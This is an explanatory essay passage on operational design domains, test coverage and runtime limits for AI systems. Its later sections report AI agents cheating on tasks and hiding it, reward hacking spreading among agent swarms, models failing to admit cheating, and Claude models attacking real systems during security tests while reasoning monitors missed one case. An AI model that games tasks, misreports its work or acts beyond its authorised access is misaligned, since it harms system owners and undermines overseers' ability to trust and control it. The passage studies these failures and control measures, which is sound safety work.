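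Even full coverage would not prove that the AI is safe. The largest reduction in the table came from assuming that the other aircraft always flies level, which real aircraft don't. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart also assumes that the AI won't tell the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, an error that tests ought to catch. And a combination counts as covered after a single record, even if the AI's advice was wrong. Stefani and colleagues accept this last point and describe their coverage measure as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

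Coverage also doesn't measure how often each condition occurs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore assigns probabilities to the conditions in an ODD and draws test cases in those proportions.

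A companion to the coverage study, by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measures such mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

Here *P* is a condition's expected share in use and *Q* is its share in the test data. The result is zero when the two match for every condition. The formula gives 0.36 for Wiesbrock's first tester and 0.68 for the second. Under the companion study's rules of thumb, a value above 0.30 is poor and one of 0.50 or more is a failure. The researchers suggested these cut-offs, and EASA has set none.

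Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, measure test coverage over written criteria, which can be applied to a chatbot even though it has no altitude or closing speed to divide into intervals. Before testing, evaluators declare an operating environment, which describes the users and the setting, and an operational envelope, which describes acceptable behaviour. In a hypothetical example, the criteria for a public-health chatbot answering questions during a measles outbreak require it to ask about vaccination when a user's status is unknown and to decline questions about other diseases. If experts gave these two criteria weights of 3 and 1, testing only the first would yield 75% coverage, whether the chatbot passed or failed. Declaring the environment and envelope makes it harder to present a test about measles as evidence about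 medicine in general, but does not restrict what the chatbot does after the test.

### Limits that apply while an agent works

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing the limits during use for agents that plan a task with a language model and then carry it out with software tools or a robot. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Three layers check the plan at different times.

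| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The request, policies and ethics | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Before and during the task, using sensor data | Whether the surroundings are within the ODD | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
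| Functional | Continuously during movement | Distance, speed and force | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

The team argues that the layers should be separate because the information they need arrives at different times. When the robot plans its route, it cannot yet detect a person who will later step into the corridor.

The ODD belongs to the operational layer. Bensalem and colleagues define it as a certified subset of all possible states of the world, described along five dimensions. Three follow existing ODD standards: physical (layout and obstacles), perceptual (sensors and visibility) and contextual (matters such as the time of day and how many people are present). The team adds governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy. For example, a robot may be physically able to enter a room that is off limits under the institution's rules.

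Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and the maximum time before the next checkpoint. An operator might let the robot work alone for an hour in a quiet corridor but, when the corridor is crowded, require a check every ten minutes and forbid the use of its arm. If the robot leaves its ODD, the operational layer restricts the plan, calls for a person or brings the robot to a minimal risk condition. Software can enforce a list of tools or a time limit exactly, but it can only estimate whether the corridor is crowded, and a wrong estimate can leave the robot with too much freedom.

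If the three layers work as intended with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

P(all three work) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the whole system succeeds at least 97% of the time, because in the worst case the layers' failures never coincide and add up to 3%. This holds even if the layers don't fail independently, which is useful because several of them may rely on the same language model. But 97% is a weak guarantee for a robot among frail people. At 20 tasks a day, it would allow more than one failure every two days. Guaranteeing at most one failure per million tasks would require each layer to fail no more than about once in three million.

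Measuring such probabilities is an unsolved problem. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so standard statistics for independent trials don't apply. Changing the language model also means estimating the probabilities again. The work is a position paper with an illustrative example and no experiment of its own. It describes its formulas as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

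The paper cites a 2024 benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% on the content they produced but only 30.4% on their behaviour. This fits the view that checking text is not enough, though the team accepts that it doesn't prove the need for three layers. The scores also describe agents that are now two years old. The claim that three layers is the minimum depends partly on how the team defines a layer, because it counts a single component that performs the checks in sequence as three hidden layers.

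### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which its AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

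The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It grants the company relief from certain state rules for 12 months, "solely as outlined in the Proposal" the company submitted, and states that this is not an endorsement. The agreement calls the arrangement "regulatory mitigation", so treating it as a deployment envelope is an interpretation. It can still be compared with the four requirements for a real limit in driving: declared conditions, a way to detect whether they hold, operation only while they hold, and a fallback.

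The pilot meets the first requirement, since the disease, the treatments and the period are fixed in advance. Detecting when a case is outside the envelope is only partly possible. Software can easily check whether a drug is on a short list, but the AI also has to recognise whether the patient has acne. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, it won't detect that the patient is outside the envelope, because that check relies on the same mistaken judgement.

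For the same reason, the list cannot ensure that the AI prescribes only to suitable patients. It does rule out stronger oral drugs, which limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause. In Khlaaf's terms, it reduces the severity of the hazard more than its frequency. The legal relief would not cover a prescription outside the proposal, so the company has a reason to stay within the limits even where software can't enforce them.

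Physician review comes closest to a fallback, but it weakens as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. From the 101st patient onward, a physician may discover a mistake only after the AI has issued the prescription, and after the 500th, a physician may never see it. A fallback like those used in automated driving would also have to act when a case may fall outside the deployment envelope, for instance by referring patients to a doctor whenever the AI is unsure that they have acne.

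The early stages are short given how much trust follows them. By the zero-accident formula from road testing, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the serious error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would lower that bound to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every serious error and that later patients resemble the first ones.

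## Can a general-purpose model be given a bounded domain?

Companies build the same general-purpose model into many products, so one might use it to draft contracts and another to answer questions about a rash. The collision-avoidance systems, the skin-cancer classifier and Utah's acne prescriber each performed one task, so their makers could ask which conditions mattered for that task. Critics object that a general-purpose model has no single task and therefore no domain to declare.

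The objection contains four separate claims:

- The model has too many uses for anyone to assess.
- Open-ended language has no measurable boundary, so the system can't tell when it has left its domain.
- The developer does not control how other people deploy or misuse the model.
- Dangerous capabilities remain in the model, whatever use anyone declares.

### Too many uses to assess

The European Union faced this problem when drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", a term from product-safety law. Systems for purposes such as immigration control or education counted as high-risk and had to meet safety requirements. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, object that a growing number of systems had no intended purpose. GPT-3, a leading language model of its time, had come out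 ten months before the proposal. Policymakers added provisions for such models only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the text was already built around end uses.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, like the June 2023 draft, regulates AI systems based on their intended purpose. It also sets separate duties for the general-purpose models inside them. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has generally had to document how it trained and tested the model and which tasks the model is intended to perform. It also has to tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. The Act doesn't require anyone to assess every possible use of the model in advance. If one of those companies makes a tool for screening job applicants, that tool has an intended purpose, and the Act treats it as high-risk.

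Khlaaf agrees that evaluating a general-purpose model without a defined domain is "intractable", and therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks.

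The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because aircraft designs change slowly, while developers may replace a model within months, and each replacement could require reassessing every product built on it. Still, the number of assessments would grow only with the number of uses that companies offer. Khlaaf's proposal works less well for a chatbot sold for whatever users want to ask. Its maker would have to either restrict it to a list of assessed uses or leave most uses unassessed.

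Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a specific use is easier to assess because engineers can predict many of its hazards from the function and its surroundings. They suggest asking what a careless or malicious person might do in the same role. Microsoft could have anticipated the failure of its chatbot Tay this way. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages. A narrow function can also remove hazards. A medical advice application does not need to query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons, so its makers should block such queries.

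Bloomfield and Rushby also want assurance for the model itself, perhaps to a higher standard than for any one application, because the model handles requests from all of them. Suppose it makes one serious error per million requests. A product that sends it 10,000 requests a day would receive such an error about once every 100 days, but a thousand such products would together receive about ten a day.

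A domain can be very broad and still have a definition. Level 5 driving automation, for example, covers all the road conditions that a human driver could manage. This definition works because driving is a single task and people broadly agree on what a competent driver can do. "Whatever a competent person could do" is a much less informative definition for a general-purpose model, because a nurse and a tax adviser handle different questions and make different mistakes. Human competence could define a broad domain for one task, such as translating from French to English, but someone would still have to choose the task.

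### Testing a sample of uses

Testers could try to avoid this work by testing the model on a sample of tasks and treating the result as typical. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

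OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst model, in 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The 0.8% cheating rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it depends on the mix of cases, as the accuracy of Wiesbrock's cat-and-dog classifier does. A company with a different mix of tasks may not see eight cheats per thousand. Here are two invented agents with the same averages as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

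| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate when clearing a cache | 20% | 4.1% |
| Cheating rate in each of the other 24 scenarios | 0% | 4.1% |
| Average over the 25 scenarios | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Rate at a company where half the tasks are clearing caches | 10% | 4.1% |
| Rate at a company that never clears caches | 0% | 4.1% |

Agent A has the better average but would cheat more than twice as often as Agent B at the first company. Without exposure data for its own tasks, a company can't tell which of the two companies it resembles. Even with that data, the calculation would leave out tasks unlike any of the 25 scenarios, just as tests of listed driving scenarios leave out unlisted ones. The average also counts a cheat that deletes a replaceable file the same as one that falsifies a safety record.

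An agent's rate of cheating can also depend on the agents around it, an effect that a test of agents working alone would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If those two rates held elsewhere, the overall rate would be 6.2% in a network where one agent in ten had a cheating neighbour, and 23% where half did.

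Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a stronger reading of the results, that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. This reading has some support from an August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason for caution, but a low rate is weaker grounds for confidence, because the 25 scenarios may not include the situation in which the model would cheat. Once companies use an agent, they could collect exposure data from their own logs and use it to weight the results by the tasks they give the agent.

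### No measurable boundary in language

A car can compare an estimate of rainfall with a limit of 2.5 mm per hour, but no instrument measures how medical a question is. Suppose a company declares that its assistant is only for cooking, and a user asks whether reheated rice is safe during pregnancy. The question concerns both cooking and medicine. The company could train a classifier to sort such questions, but the classifier would be most likely to make mistakes in borderline cases like this one.

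The problem extends beyond language. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the domain people write down differs from the one in which a machine-learning model works. People describe an ODD in terms of road layouts and weather, while the model processes arrays of numbers. In their example, an image-recognition program mistook street art on a building for a bus. A written ODD for city streets would be unlikely to exclude painted walls. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may also differ from those that are hard for the model.

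Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find its actual domain and then monitoring for departures from it. They are unsure how feasible this is, and retraining the model could change the result.

Asking the model whether it has crossed a boundary is unreliable. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described experiments in which models did not consistently admit that they had tried to cheat when asked. They described the attempt as wrong less than half the time, and often said a prohibited action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

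### When the declared boundary is false

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

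The models had evidence that the boundary was false, but responded to it in different ways.

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that they were real, the model largely continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on.
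- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that nobody had authorised this.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

In automated-driving terms, the declared conditions did not hold and the models failed to act properly on the evidence. In the last incident, the model also had no usable fallback because it had no way to end the task safely. The conditions were unusual in that the models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

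Anthropic had not previously tested models in an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems, but it has since recreated such a situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models showed the tested behaviours roughly 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and says that how to test representatively for a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

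### Small domains for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rely on guards, simpler components that check an AI system and can override it. The AI can then have a complicated domain that nobody fully understands, as long as each guard has a small one that engineers can check. Bloomfield and Rushby call the guard's domain a micro-ODD.

One proposal is to give a self-driving car several backup guards, each for a particular situation. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras could look further ahead and a guard could slow the car. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and choose the matching guard. Engineers would have to verify the detector too, but its task is much simpler than driving.

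The proposal concerns cars and similar machines, but it can extend to a language model that acts through other software. For example, an agent that pays invoices may have open-ended instructions and reasoning, but a guard can check whether the recipient is on an approved list and the amount is below a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that it doesn't matter how an AI produced a design, plan or program code if a reliable tool can verify the result. But the tool has its own domain. An aircraft simulator may not work for an unusually asymmetric aeroplane, and no reliable tool exists for checking many real-world strategies or most conversation.

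A guard must also have its own source of information. If a car's guard uses the driving software's picture of the road, neither can detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it ran new monitors on its incident records. The monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

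A working network barrier would not have depended on that reasoning. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Checking whether a computer can reach the internet is far easier than checking whether a model understands its situation, but somebody still has to do it. Guards with small domains can therefore make up for the lack of a boundary in language when the harm has to pass through something measurable, such as a payment or a network connection. They offer much less protection when the harm is in the text itself, as with bad medical advice.

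### Deployment by other people

How much control a developer has depends on how it releases the model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can block requests, restrict tools and close accounts. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), anyone with suitable computers can run the model without those restrictions. The licence may still list permitted uses, but that list restrains users no more than the Autopilot warning in Tesla's owner's manual did.

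Khlaaf's approach can make the company that chooses a use responsible for assessing it, even if another company developed the model. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. This makes sense when a hospital adapts a chatbot for diagnosis, because the hospital knows its patients and staff better than the developer does. But the hospital also needs enough information about the model to assess this use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that further training for a specific purpose can unintentionally weaken a model's protections.

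Neither approach stops deliberate misuse. A criminal won't carry out a risk assessment, and may lie about the purpose of a request. A program's owner and an attacker can use the same words to ask for help finding its flaws. They differ in whether they have permission, and the developer can check that only with information from outside the conversation, such as proof of ownership. A guard can block some harmful actions whatever the user's motive, but only where someone has installed it and the user can't remove it.

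### Capabilities beyond the declared use

Engineers of self-driving cars worry that a car will perform badly outside its ODD, but a general-purpose model may be dangerous outside its declared use because it performs well there. Even if a company declares that a model is only for customer service, the model can still contain what it learned about attacking computers.

*We have no science of safe AI*, a report by Janků, Reddel and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that safety standards should depend on what a model can do rather than how people use it, because one general-purpose model can take on many roles at once. They think a model that could cause a catastrophe should meet very high standards even if its developer uses it only for low-stakes tasks or doesn't deploy it at all. They compare such a model to a drone built for family photographs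 that can also carry heavy loads, which they think should face the same scrutiny as a military drone. They add that training a model on human feedback suppresses its dangerous capabilities without removing them, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this training.

Anthropic's incidents support the point about undeployed models. They occurred in the kind of tests the company runs before release, and one involved an internal research model. Neither a deployment envelope for a finished product nor separate assessments of each product would have covered them. Such assessments also provide little information about what a thief could do with stolen weights. Bloomfield and Rushby's restricted medical application protects against its own users, but leaves the capability available to anyone who can reach the underlying model another way.

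The AI Act now includes a capability-based standard alongside its rules on intended purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of a model with such capabilities must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce any large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever products the model ends up in. Training computation is only a rough measure of capability, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

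A standard based only on capability would ignore differences in risk, because the same model is more dangerous with access to a bank's payment system than without it. Janků and colleagues themselves borrow a framework from car safety that considers severity, exposure (here, the likelihood of a failure) and controllability, and the last two depend partly on how people use the model. They find both hard to estimate for advanced AI, and concede that there isn't yet enough information to decide how high the standard should be.

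Bounded domains could still contribute to such a standard. Janků and colleagues count staying within defined limits in a model's favour, and they recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could first argue that its model is incapable of causing one. If the model is capable, the developer could argue that its controls are strong enough, and an enforced domain could be one of those controls. The domain would have to withstand everything the model can do, including things no customer has asked for. Anthropic checked its product safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that one set would have blocked all three, but another would have missed one.
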